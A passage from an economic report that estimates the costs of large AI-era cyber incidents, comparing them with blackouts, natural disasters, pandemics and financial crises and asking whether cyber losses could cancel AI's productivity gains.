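| Blackout (Lloyd's, 2015) | United States, mostly within five years | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Within a 1-in-200-year benchmark |
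| Worse version of WannaCry or NotPetya (GovAI) | World, one attack | About $100 billion | Described only as plausible |
| Serious AI failure (OECD, 2026) | United States, one event | $11–85 billion | None reported |
| AI-driven attacks, low threat (Osman and colleagues, 2024) | Major economies | 0.02–0.25% of GDP | None reported |

### How likely are they?

How much a worst-case attack adds to the average yearly cost of cyber incidents depends on its probability. If the $3.5 trillion attack had a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, it would add $17.5 billion. At 1 in 30, it would add $117 billion, which is more than GovAI's estimate of the world's additional spending on defence.

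Lloyd's called the attack in its blackout scenario improbable but technically possible, and placed it within the 1-in-200-year range of events that insurers have to be able to survive. This probability is a rough judgement by specialists, because too few attacks on power grids have been observed to calculate a frequency.

Estimates for AI-driven incidents rest on even less evidence. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out that someone can know that AI helps with certain cyber tasks without knowing how much it will increase the frequency or severity of attacks across an economy. There is little history to draw on, the models change quickly, and their behavior in tests does not always predict their behavior in real use. The researchers would prefer that governments reduce weaknesses and limit how far damage can spread, which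 makes sense however likely attacks are.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey about AI-driven events that kill many people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of at least one by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 15% chance of one by 2031. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure.

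In another study, by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 experts estimated a 10% chance that rogue or weaponised AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, meaning a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, according to CFO Dive. The two surveys give similar answers, but people who study AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Both questions also cover much more than cyber incidents.

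The $100 billion threshold is also low in terms of growth, at less than 0.1% of a year's world output. With a power-law exponent of 1.5, an event above the threshold would cost $300 billion on average, and a 15% chance of one such event over five years would add about $9 billion a year to the expected cost. With an exponent of 1.1, the average event would cost $1.1 trillion and the addition would be $33 billion a year. Both additions are small compared with $500 billion, so the main reason to worry about catastrophes is the damage a single very bad year would do.

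### What insurers pay for

Insurance can shorten the interruption by giving the victim money to rebuild, though it does not undo the loss of output. Companies worldwide pay only about $15 billion a year for cyber insurance, which is small compared with even the $200 billion that businesses lose in the GovAI estimate.

A typical cyber insurance policy pays for investigators, lawyers, data recovery and the income a company loses while its systems are down. Many policies also cover ransom payments and failures at a supplier, often with lower limits. They usually exclude war and failures of public infrastructure such as the electricity grid or the internet's main connections. Many also exclude physical damage, and property insurers often exclude damage caused by a cyberattack, so a company may have no cover for a machine wrecked in an attack.

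NotPetya led insurers to rewrite their exclusions. The drug maker Merck claimed for its losses under its property insurance, but several insurers refused to pay because they regarded the Russian military attack as an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023 because the exclusion in its policies covered only hostile or warlike action in the traditional sense, and the remaining insurers settled in early 2024. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, a category that would include many of the worst scenarios.

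Insurers have good reason to set such limits, because one failure can trigger claims in many industries at once. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* calls this accumulation risk. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies using the same program may owe a century's worth of average claims in the year the program fails. Car insurers rarely face this problem, because one accident seldom causes many others.

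Insurance covers a small share of large losses. Parametrix estimated that it would cover 10% to 20% of what the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, insurers pay about $21 billion of the $243 billion loss, or 9%. In the most severe version, they pay about $71 billion.

AI can also make it unclear which insurance policy should pay. CyberCube's *Machine State of Mind* notes that an AI system can cause harm by making things up, without any break-in. If an AI agent gives a thousand customers the same wrong engineering advice, the claim might fall under a company's professional liability insurance instead of its cyber policy. A single faulty model could then lead to claims under several kinds of insurance at once, including some whose prices do not yet reflect the risk.

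Victims, their creditors and sometimes the government bear the uninsured losses. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance when hackers stopped its factories, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company. If an attack had stopped 20 companies of that size in the same month, guarantees of the same size for each would have totalled £30 billion, or about 1% of British GDP.

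## Comparison with disasters, blackouts, pandemics and financial crises

The largest cyber incidents so far have cost about as much as a short blackout, relative to the size of the economies they hit. No known cyber incident has caused a trillion dollars of damage, but pandemics and financial crises have. Their history is also evidence of how output recovers, which can matter more than the size of the initial loss.

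### Twelve shocks in one table

The table gives lost output as a share of one year's GDP of the area named in brackets, so a 12% fall that lasts a month counts as 1%. The last column shows how long the shortfall lasted or, for Covid-19 and the 2008 crisis, how long output took to regain its earlier level.

| Event | Output lost | Capital destroyed | Duration | Area affected | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
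| Three-day week, 1974 | 0.6% (UK) | None | Nine weeks | Most British businesses | Mostly by the next quarter |
| North American blackout, 2003 | 0.03–0.09% (US) | Almost none | Hours to four days | 50 million people in the US and Canada | About a month |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 0.1–0.2% (US) | About 1% of GDP | Weeks, including the flooding | Gulf Coast | About half a year nationally, far longer in New Orleans |
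| Financial crisis, 2008 | About 4% (world, in 2009) | None | 18 months in the US | World, mainly rich countries | Over five years in most of the worst-hit countries |
| Covid-19, 2020 | About 6% (world, in 2020) | None | About two years | World | About a year |
| Texas power failure, 2021 | 0.03% (US, industry only) | About 0.1% of GDP | About four days | Texas | One to two months |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 0.1% (Spain) | Almost none | Under a day | Spain and Portugal | Within the quarter |
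| Energy shock, 2026 | 0.3–0.4% (world, forecast) | Unknown | Since late February | World | Not yet clear |
| MyDoom worm, 2004 | Up to 0.09% (world, disputed) | None | Two to three weeks | World | Weeks |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 0.01% (world) | Data and software | Hours to spread, weeks to repair | Ukraine and many multinationals | Weeks to months |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 0.02% (US) | None | Mostly under a week | World | Days |
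| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | 0.06% (UK) | None known | Five weeks, then a gradual restart | One carmaker and its suppliers | About 11 weeks |

The rows measure slightly different things. The rows for cyber incidents and the 2003 and 2025 blackouts give estimates of total cost, which probably overstate lost output because they include repairs and some sales that went to other firms. The rows for Covid-19 and 2008 compare world output with the IMF's forecasts from before each shock. In 2020, for instance, output fell by about 3%, whereas the IMF had forecast growth of 3.3%.

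A loss that is small relative to world output can also be large for one country. A Ukrainian official put NotPetya's cost to Ukraine at up to 0.5% of the country's GDP, about 40 times the attack's global cost as a share of world output.

The American weather agency NOAA put the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion. The Congressional Budget Office expected the storm to slow national growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, at an annual rate, in the second half of 2005, which works out at 0.1% to 0.2% of a year's output. By early 2006 the American economy was growing at an annual rate of more than 5%. But the 2010 census counted 29% fewer people in New Orleans than the 2000 census had, and the storm caused most of that decline.

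### What blackouts show about sudden stops

A blackout is the closest physical equivalent of a large computer failure, because nearly all work stops at once while the buildings and machines stay intact. A software bug contributed to the 2003 blackout by silencing the alarms in an Ohio control room, so operators did not know for over an hour that their power lines were failing.

The official American and Canadian investigation estimated that the August 2003 blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's GDP fell by 0.7% that month, or about 0.06% of a year's output, and rebounded in September. Spain's main employers' association estimated that the 2025 blackout there cost €1.6 billion, about 0.1% of GDP, and the economy still grew at a healthy rate that quarter.

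Britain's three-day week lasted much longer. To save coal during a dispute with the miners, the government allowed most businesses electricity on only three days a week from 1 January to 7 March 1974, yet GDP fell by only about 2.5% that quarter. Essential services were exempt, and many other firms found work that staff could do by daylight or candlelight. Firms also knew in advance which days they would have power, whereas victims of a cyberattack don't know when their systems will work again.

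Widely quoted estimates put the total cost of the Texas power failure of February 2021 at $80 billion to $130 billion, but they mix property damage with lost output. The 0.03% in the table comes from the fall in American industrial production that month, which was a little over 2% and mostly due to the cold. According to the grid's operator, the whole grid was less than five minutes from collapse, and restarting it could have taken weeks. The cost of a near miss therefore understates the risk, and the same may be true of cyber incidents that were stopped in time.

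### The energy shock of 2026

The most recent large shock began in late February 2026, when war in the Middle East effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Traffic through the strait fell by more than 90% (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Cormann (2026), the head of the OECD, told its member governments in June that world oil supply had fallen by 13.5%. That is close to the 13% shortfall of the 1970s.

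The OECD's estimates of the damage were fairly small. In March it said the war had erased an upgrade of about 0.3 percentage points to its forecast for 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). In June it forecast growth of 2.8%, 0.4 points less than it had expected in February. Hulten's theorem, which multiplies an industry's sales as a share of output by the proportion lost, gives a similar figure. At the $92 a barrel the OECD assumed, oil sales are roughly 2.7% of world output, so a 13.5% loss of oil comes to a little under 0.4% of output.

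The OECD also modelled a disruption that kept energy prices 50% above market expectations until autumn 2027. Growth would be 2.1% in 2026 and 1.8% in 2027, leaving output about 2% below the main forecast. Tolomia (2026), in *The OECD slashes its global growth forecast*, notes that this would be the deepest slowdown in 40 years apart from the pandemic and the 2008 crisis.

The main forecast proved too pessimistic. According to Nordqvist's *OECD sees global growth holding up after energy shock* (2026), the disruption had done less immediate harm by September than feared. In December the OECD raised its 2026 growth forecast to 3.2%, the same as before the war. Investment in AI had meanwhile pushed growth up (Euronews' *OECD raises 2026 global GDP growth forecast to 3.2% despite energy shock* (2026)), so the shock may still have had a cost. A costly cyber incident could be just as hard to spot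 in GDP figures if it happened during a boom.

Governments and companies also stockpile oil, but nobody can stockpile a cloud service, so the energy shock is less reassuring about sudden stops than about slow shortages.

### Destroyed factories are not the main cause of lasting losses

The amount of physical damage appears to be a poor guide to how long an economic loss lasts. Hurricane Katrina destroyed capital worth about 1% of American GDP, but national output recovered within months. After the 2008 financial crisis, output in many countries stayed low for years, although the crisis had destroyed no factories.

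Economies tend to replace what they lose. If a port loses five of its ten cranes, the first replacement will earn far more than the tenth crane did, because ships are queuing for it. Investors therefore have good reason to rebuild if they still have money and expect customers to return.

After a banking crisis, buildings and equipment are intact but credit is scarce, so firms put off investment and output often stays low long after the shock is over. Workers who stay unemployed for years also lose skills.

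The pandemic fell in between. Governments closed large parts of the economy but also paid firms to keep their staff and lent to those that had run out of cash. When the restrictions ended, most firms still had their workers, suppliers and bank accounts, so output rebounded quickly. Governments borrowed heavily to achieve this.

"Recovery" can mean that output returns either to its old level or to the path it was on before the shock. At 2% annual growth, a country that suddenly loses 8% of its output regains its old level after a little over four years, but to return to its old path it must grow faster than 2% for a time.

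### Do natural disasters leave lasting losses?

*The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) sets out four views of what happens to an economy after a disaster. Rebuilding and new ideas may make it grow faster than before. Growth may suffer at first, but replacing old equipment with modern equipment eventually leaves the country better off. Output may return to its old path, or it may never catch up because people replace what they lost with money they would otherwise have invested in something new.

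Their evidence supports the last view. They used weather records to reconstruct the winds that every country experienced from about 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008. They then compared each country's growth before and after it was hit, allowing for its long-term trend and for whatever affected all countries that year. Nobody can choose when a cyclone arrives, so the storms probably caused the differences in growth that followed them. The pattern disappeared when they deliberately assigned the storms to the wrong countries or years.

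Each extra metre per second of average exposure to cyclone winds lowered income per person by 0.37% twenty years later. For a storm year worse than 90% of those in the data, the loss was 7.4%. This loss built up over about fifteen years, at roughly half a percentage point a year, so hardly anyone would have connected it with the storm. Both rich and poor countries lost income, and those with little experience of cyclones lost more.

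Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (2010, final version 2013). For each affected country, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of unaffected countries chosen so that its income followed the same path as the affected country's before the disaster. They estimated the disaster's effect as the gap in income between the two afterwards. They ranked disasters by the share of the population killed.

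| Disasters included | Deaths per million people | Usable cases | Effect on income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | Over 233 | 4 | 10% below its starting level after ten years, instead of 18% above |
| Worst 10% | Over 17 | 18 | No significant effect |
| Worst 25% | Over 7, about the rate in Katrina | 22 | No significant effect |

The first row implies that income was about 24% lower than it would otherwise have been. But two of the four countries, Iran and Nicaragua, had revolutions in 1979, within a few years of their earthquakes. Once Cavallo and colleagues accounted for the revolutions, even the worst disasters had no significant effect. An earthquake might help cause a revolution, and some people have argued that one did in Nicaragua, where the ruling family diverted relief money, but Cavallo and colleagues could not establish this.

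The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A drag of half a point a year would lower income by about 5% after ten years, and a study of 18 countries could easily miss that amid wars, debt crises and changes in export prices. With the revolutions excluded, the finding about the worst disasters rests on two cases. Hsiang and Jina have far more data, but they have to make the strong assumption that each country's earlier trend would have continued for twenty years.

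Some of Hsiang and Jina's other results are also hard to believe. In their simulations, cyclones explain a gap of 6.2 percentage points between the annual growth rates of China and the Philippines, but the actual gap was 5.6 points. Cyclones would then explain more than the whole gap, leaving none of it to be explained by China's economic reforms. Hsiang and Jina advise caution with these simulations.

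Using data up to 2019, Cavallo, Becerra and Acevedo (2021) found in *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Economic Growth* that growth fell by 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points in the year of a very deadly disaster. Growth then returned to its old rate but did not exceed it, so the country never made up the lost output. When they ranked disasters by physical strength instead of deaths, which brought in more rich countries, the effect was negligible. This suggests that a country's wealth and institutions matter more than the physical strength of the disaster.

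None of these studies found that disasters make countries richer. A cyberattack probably wouldn't produce a net gain, even if it led companies to replace old computers with better ones.

### Financial and political crises

The evidence for lasting losses is stronger for financial crises. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, tracked output after crises in a large set of rich and poor countries. Output partly rebounded after civil wars but did not rebound significantly after financial crises. Hsiang and Jina compared their own results with those from this and other work.

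| Shock | Income compared with its old path | Years later |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war | −3.0% | 10 |
| Currency crisis | −4.0% | 10 |
| Weaker legal limits on a country's rulers | −4.0% | 10 |
| Banking crisis | −7.5% | 10 |
| Cyclone year worse than 90% of others | −7.4% | 20 |
| Cyclone year worse than 99% of others | −14.9% | 20 |

The civil war figure is doubtful. According to FORRT's *Growth Dynamics*, which records attempts to replicate the original study, the economist Mueller found in 2012 that the study had miscoded the wars and that the average civil war reduces output by 18%. Civil wars are therefore a weaker example of quick recovery than they first appeared.

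Other studies give more support to the result for banking crises. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, criticised the statistical method because small mistakes in the model of normal growth can greatly change the estimated long-run loss. They instead estimated the loss at each point in time directly, using data from 99 countries between 1974 and 2001, and found an even larger loss, around 10%, with little sign of recovery. Cecchetti, Kohler and Upper (2009) also found that many banking crises lowered GDP for years, even where growth afterwards was faster than before.

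*Recovery from Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2014) measured how long income per person took to regain its earlier peak after 100 banking crises. The average was about eight years and the median six and a half, and 43 of the countries fell into a second downturn before recovering. Of 12 countries with a full-scale banking crisis in 2007–08, only Germany and the United States had regained their peak five to six years later.

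These studies may exaggerate the damage, because banking crises often follow booms. If lending had pushed output to an unsustainable level, some of the later fall would have happened anyway. Cerra and Saxena found that forecasters tended to be too optimistic before financial crises, which fits this explanation. Much of the evidence also comes from poorer countries or from before the Second World War, so the usual loss in a rich country today is less certain.

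In later work, Cerra and Saxena argued that all kinds of recession leave permanent losses, including recessions caused by outside shocks and small policy mistakes (Equitable Growth's *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*). If they are right, a cyber incident large enough to cause a recession would do lasting harm even without a banking crisis. No cyber incident has come close to causing a recession.

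### Where a large cyber incident belongs

Most cyber incidents resemble blackouts. They leave factories intact, the cause is usually clear within days, and staff can return to work as soon as systems are restored. Jaguar Land Rover resumed normal production within about 11 weeks, and NotPetya's indirect victims kept investing, which firms often don't do after a banking crisis.

A cyberattack of this kind would have to stop half of the world's output for four to six weeks, with none of it made up later, to cost as much as the 2008 crisis or the pandemic did in its worst year. It is very hard to imagine computer failures alone doing that. Even matching the cost of Britain's three-day week would take about ten attacks the size of the one on Jaguar Land Rover within a single year.

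Quick recovery is less certain if the attacker comes back, because attackers, unlike storms, can learn from the victim's repairs. Suppose an attack stops 5% of a country's output for two weeks and the economy then recovers fully. The loss is about 0.2% of the year's output. If attackers did the same every month, the loss would be 2.3% a year. Firms might also stop building factories they expected to stand idle, which would slow growth. Hsiang and Jina note that frequent cyclones affect an economy much as faster wear on its machines would. Frequent attacks could do the same by forcing companies to replace software and equipment early.

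Recovery usually depends on help from places the shock did not reach. After Katrina, repair crews and building materials came from other states. Spain restarted its grid in 2025 partly with electricity from France and Morocco. A software flaw that stops companies in fifty countries at once leaves few places that can send help. A supplier can send the same fix to every country, but that is not enough if technicians have to visit each machine, as they did after the CrowdStrike update.

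If a cyber incident becomes worse than a blackout, the most likely reason is lost trust. Blackouts don't make people doubt their bank balances. But if attackers corrupted the records of several large banks and this started a banking crisis, the loss should be compared with the losses of 7.5% to 10% after such crises, though it would probably be smaller if the banks' loans were sound.

In a large incident, the number of computers that stop therefore matters much less than whether firms and banks lose enough money or confidence to cut investment. No incident on record has yet had that effect.

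### Was October 2026 like January 2020?

"It is January 2020 all over again," Azhar wrote on 23 October 2026, two days after the fix for the PHP flaws came out. He meant that something dangerous was spreading quickly, most people had not noticed, and those who had were worried.

The comparison with the pandemic holds up in several ways. Hardly anyone was immune to the new coronavirus, and nearly every PHP website was likewise exposed, because the flaws had been in the language for more than a decade (Whittaker). Both threats crossed borders quickly. Cloudflare saw millions of attempts to exploit the flaws after they became public, according to TechCentral's *PHP flaws trigger global scramble as hackers pounce* (2026). In both cases, people who protected themselves also protected others, since attackers can use a captured website to attack its visitors.

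Cyberattacks can spread faster than a biological virus. Azhar cites a Chinese group that, according to Microsoft, used AI agents to make 2,900 login attempts a minute across more than 2,250 organisations and gained control of cloud accounts in under three hours. The coronavirus took weeks to spread that widely.

The biggest difference from the Covid-19 pandemic is that the fix came first. The largest web hosts had months to prepare before the PHP flaws became public, whereas vaccines reached the public almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Copying a patch also costs almost nothing, while vaccinating the world took billions of doses and years of work.

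Attacks through the PHP flaws also did not spread from victim to victim, as an epidemic does. If each patient infects 2.5 others, one case leads to more than 9,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. Hacking one website does not automatically compromise others, so the number of victims depends on how much work the attackers do. Cheap AI agents have loosened that limit, and someone could write a worm that spreads by itself, as NotPetya did, but nobody is known to have released one for these flaws.

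The weeks that followed were also very different. Six weeks after Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January 2020, there were about 95,000 confirmed Covid-19 cases in more than 80 countries, and Italy had closed its schools. Six weeks after Azhar's essay, the OECD was raising its growth forecast, and Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response to the flaws had been an overreaction.

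Zoe Kleinman of the BBC likened the flaws to an unexploded bomb and said she had never seen such a dramatic response to a cyber event that had not happened yet (Slashdot, *Zoe Kleinman*, 2026). Lee (*PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026) regards finding and fixing the flaws as a victory for defenders. Both descriptions fit the large websites better than Azhar's does, because the sites' owners mostly dealt with the danger before it did any harm.

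They fit neglected websites less well. The security blog avleonov reported in November that millions of exposed PHP services were still unpatched, and that attackers had used the flaws in a campaign that included deliberately destroying data. The damage has been limited so far, but attackers can keep using the flaws as long as those machines stay online. Covid-19 similarly kept circulating long after most people in rich countries had been vaccinated.

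Azhar's case is also broader than PHP. On the same day as the PHP fix, the makers of Node.js, another widely used tool for running websites, also patched a critical flaw. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare expects such emergencies every week for a couple of years. Each patch protects against only one flaw, so weekly emergencies would resemble a series of unrelated outbreaks, each with its own vaccine, more than a single pandemic. The yearly cost would depend mainly on how quickly people install each fix and how often attackers find a flaw before defenders do.

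During the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, office staff could work from home, shops could sell online, and governments could send money to people's bank accounts because computers and networks kept working. A severe cyber incident that disabled those networks for a long time would take away these ways of limiting economic damage, although people could still meet in person and factories could still run whatever they can operate by hand.

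## Could the losses cancel the gains from automation?

Krugman's forecast that AI hacking will make people poorer for several years is one version of a wider argument, which says that cyber losses could use up everything AI adds to output. The argument has four premises:

1. AI adds only a limited amount to output.
2. Cyber losses rise as AI spreads.
3. Those losses grow faster than output, so they take a rising share of it.
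4. Defenders do not catch up.

Even if all four are true, the losses cancel the gains only if the increase in losses is at least as large as the gains, so the argument depends mostly on the size of each.

### How much AI might add

Several of the best-known forecasts multiply four numbers:

TFP gain = share of output from exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth giving to AI × labour cost saved × labour's share of value added

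*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula and estimates a gain of 6.8%. The table follows the side-by-side comparison in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. An exposed task is one that AI could speed up or take over.

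| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth giving to AI | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Different estimates of how much work is exposed to AI explain the largest part of the gap. Acemoglu relies on a study that looked at jobs task by task, while Aghion and Bunel prefer one that looked at the abilities each job requires. The papers also differ on the share of exposed tasks worth giving to AI. Acemoglu uses an estimate for computer vision at current prices, while Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about half within ten years. They also include an experiment that Acemoglu leaves out of his main estimate, in which programmers became 56% more productive.

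Aghion and Bunel are more convincing on prices. Acemoglu's 23% would be right only if AI got no cheaper for a decade, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. The experiments behind both forecasts also used models from 2023 or earlier, which could do far less than current ones. But Acemoglu fairly points out that the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. He expects smaller savings on harder work, which would lower his estimate to 0.53%.

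GDP can rise by more than total factor productivity because firms also invest in new equipment. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years, or by up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation. He notes that the extra investment does not by itself make people better off, because they consume less to fund it.

Aghion and Bunel also use a historical comparison. If AI matches the digital boom in the United States around 2000, productivity growth rises by 0.8 percentage points a year, and if it matches the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, by 1.3 points. These figures come from measured productivity, so they already include whatever computer viruses and the year-2000 repairs cost at the time, while the task formula subtracts no such losses. In both methods the faster growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI,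 although they think AI could also raise growth permanently by helping people find new ideas.

Most other forecasts are closer to Aghion and Bunel's. The OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, and up to 50% less in several other G7 members. Productivity in the G7 grew by only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD report quoted by Conversable Economist. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates a gain of up to 0.9 points a year for American TFP. The OECD's December 2026 outlook gives a lower range of 0.2 to 0.6 points.

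Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about American economic growth for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecast. This agreement is surprising because AI company staff might have been expected to predict much faster growth.

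*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's own institute, gives the widest range of estimates. It describes three possible paths to 2030 and attaches no probabilities to them. American GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In those scenarios, AI does 4%, 12% and nearly a third of all tasks, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The model leaves out catastrophic risks, business cycles and financial disruption, so these gains do not account for any large cyber losses.

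So far, the gains from automation that cyber losses might cancel are mostly forecasts. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find that AI's effect on overall productivity still appears small, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth probably began for other reasons. But they think large and lasting effects are likely.

Some of the measured gains may also come from harmful activity. Acemoglu counts AI-powered attacks, and the arms race between attackers and defenders, among the "bad" new tasks that AI could create. Spending on these tasks can raise GDP while leaving people worse off. He illustrates this with a ratio from research on social media, where about $53 of revenue came with $19 of harm. At that ratio, a 2% rise in GDP would come with a 0.72% fall in welfare (2% × 19/53). He calls the calculation very speculative,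 and nobody knows whether the ratio for cybersecurity is similar.

### How far losses would have to rise

Cyber losses that take a constant share of output don't change its growth rate, so faster growth from AI eventually outweighs them. Suppose AI raises growth from 2% to 3% a year, but cyber losses jump immediately from zero to 5% of output and stay there. People are worse off at first, but after a little over five years the extra growth has made up for the losses, and from then on they are better off than they would have been without AI.

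To cancel the gain for good, losses have to keep rising for as long as AI keeps adding to growth. If AI multiplies output by *G* over some period, the share lost has to rise over that period by

*L* = 1 − 1/*G*

One extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years multiplies output by 1.01^10, or 1.105. The break-even rise in losses, which would cancel this gain, is 1 − 1/1.105, or about 9.5% of GDP. The last column of the table compares the resulting losses with today's losses, which Lukosiute and colleagues estimate at about 0.45% of world output.

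| Forecast | AI adds to output | Rise in losses that cancels it (share of GDP) | Losses compared with today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, TFP, ten years | 0.66% | 0.66% | 2.5 times |
| Acemoglu, highest GDP figure, ten years | 1.56% | 1.5% | 4.4 times |
| OECD, 0.4 points a year for ten years | 4.1% | 3.9% | 10 times |
| Aghion and Bunel, ten years | 6.8% | 6.4% | 15 times |
| One point a year for ten years | 10.5% | 9.5% | 22 times |
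| OECD, 1.3 points a year for ten years | 13.8% | 12.1% | 28 times |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, by 2030 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 4.5 times |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, by 2030 | 8.3% | 7.7% | 18 times |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, by 2030 | 32% | 24% | 55 times |

If Acemoglu is right, the argument is serious. Losses would have to grow about 9% a year faster than output to reach 2.5 times today's share in ten years. Gartner forecasts that security spending will grow 12.5%, which is perhaps 7% faster than world output in money terms and not far below that pace. The size of today's losses is also uncertain. If they are 0.9% of output, the top of the range, they could cancel the gains without doubling as a share of output.

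Cyber losses would have to grow 36% a year faster than output for a decade to cancel one percentage point of annual growth. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about a third in 2024, but that was only one year, and most of the money went to fraudsters, who can still spend it. The labour and equipment that these losses use up amount to about 0.2% of world output, and that share would have to rise almost fiftyfold to cancel the same growth.

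The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost about 0.06% of British GDP. Cancelling one percentage point of Britain's annual growth would take roughly 16 attacks of that size in the first year, 32 in the second and about 160 in the tenth, assuming competitors made up none of the lost output.

Even 160 such attacks a year would not cancel the gains if AI continued to speed up growth after that. An extra percentage point of growth a year raises output by 64% over 50 years, so losses would have to reach 39% of GDP to cancel it. People would presumably stop using many of their computers long before losses got that high.

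### If attacks wear out capital faster

The calculation so far treats losses as output that disappears each year. Attacks can also destroy capital or make it obsolete, which lowers output in later years. Robert Solow's growth model, published in 1956, is the standard way to estimate this effect.

In the model, people invest a fixed share of output. Capital stops growing relative to output when that investment is just enough to replace what wears out and to equip a growing, more productive workforce:

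capital ÷ output = investment share ÷ (depreciation + population growth + technology growth)

Suppose an economy invests 24% of its output, and its population and technology growth total 3% a year. If 5% of its capital depreciates each year, capital settles at 0.24 ÷ (0.03 + 0.05), or 3 times annual output. If cyber incidents raise depreciation to 6%, capital settles at 0.24 ÷ (0.03 + 0.06), or about 2.67 times annual output.

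When a third of income goes to the owners of capital, long-run output is proportional to the square root of that ratio. The square root of 8/9 is 0.943, so output settles about 5.7% below its old path. The result would be the same with an investment share of 20% or 30%, because the share cancels out of the comparison.

The economy takes decades to adjust fully. In the first year, capital grows one percentage point more slowly and output about a third of a point more slowly. After ten years, output is about 2.6% below its old path, a quarter of what one extra point of growth would have added. The slowdown then fades, and output eventually grows at 3% again.

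It would take an enormous amount of damage to raise the annual depreciation rate by one percentage point. One per cent of American business capital is about $360 billion, so the United States alone would need to suffer 36 attacks a year that each destroyed $10 billion of capital. The best-known estimate of NotPetya's total worldwide cost is also $10 billion. Attackers are unlikely to do this by wrecking machines. They could more plausibly force firms to retire software early, but software is only about 4% of business capital, so it would have to lose 65% of its value each year instead of 40% to raise average depreciation by one point.

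If software lost 50% of its value a year, the average depreciation rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points and long-run output would fall by 2.4%. That loss is larger than the entire gain Acemoglu forecasts over ten years, but well below the gains in the other ten-year forecasts.

The model probably understates how much attacks could reduce output, because it assumes that people invest a fixed share of their income no matter how often attackers destroy what they buy. If they invested less because they expected more attacks, output would fall further.

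### If the damage comes in rare disasters

Suppose each year there is a 2% chance of a cyber catastrophe that costs 10% of GDP. The average cost is 0.02 × 10%, or 0.2% of GDP a year. The effect on growth depends on whether output recovers.

If the economy recovers fully the following year, output is 0.2% lower on average and the long-run growth rate stays the same. If the shortfall shrinks evenly over five years, each catastrophe costs about a quarter of a year's output in total, and the average loss rises to 0.5% a year. If output never returns to its old path, average growth falls by 0.2 percentage points, because each new catastrophe adds to the permanent damage left by earlier ones.

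If the loss were permanent, it would cancel about a fifth of an extra percentage point of annual growth. That is three times Acemoglu's estimated gain of less than 0.07 points a year. Cancelling the full point would take a permanent 10% loss about once a decade. This is a very demanding assumption, because each loss would be worse than the typical banking crisis, and no cyber incident has yet caused even a recession. Also, only the part of the risk that AI adds should count against AI.

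Average losses understate how much worse a larger catastrophe would be. A 2% chance of losing 10% of income and a 0.5% chance of losing 40% both reduce income by 0.2% on average, but losing a dollar hurts more when people are already poor. With a risk aversion coefficient of 4, which is common in research on rare disasters, people would give up about 0.25% of their income each year to avoid the first risk and about 0.6% to avoid the second.

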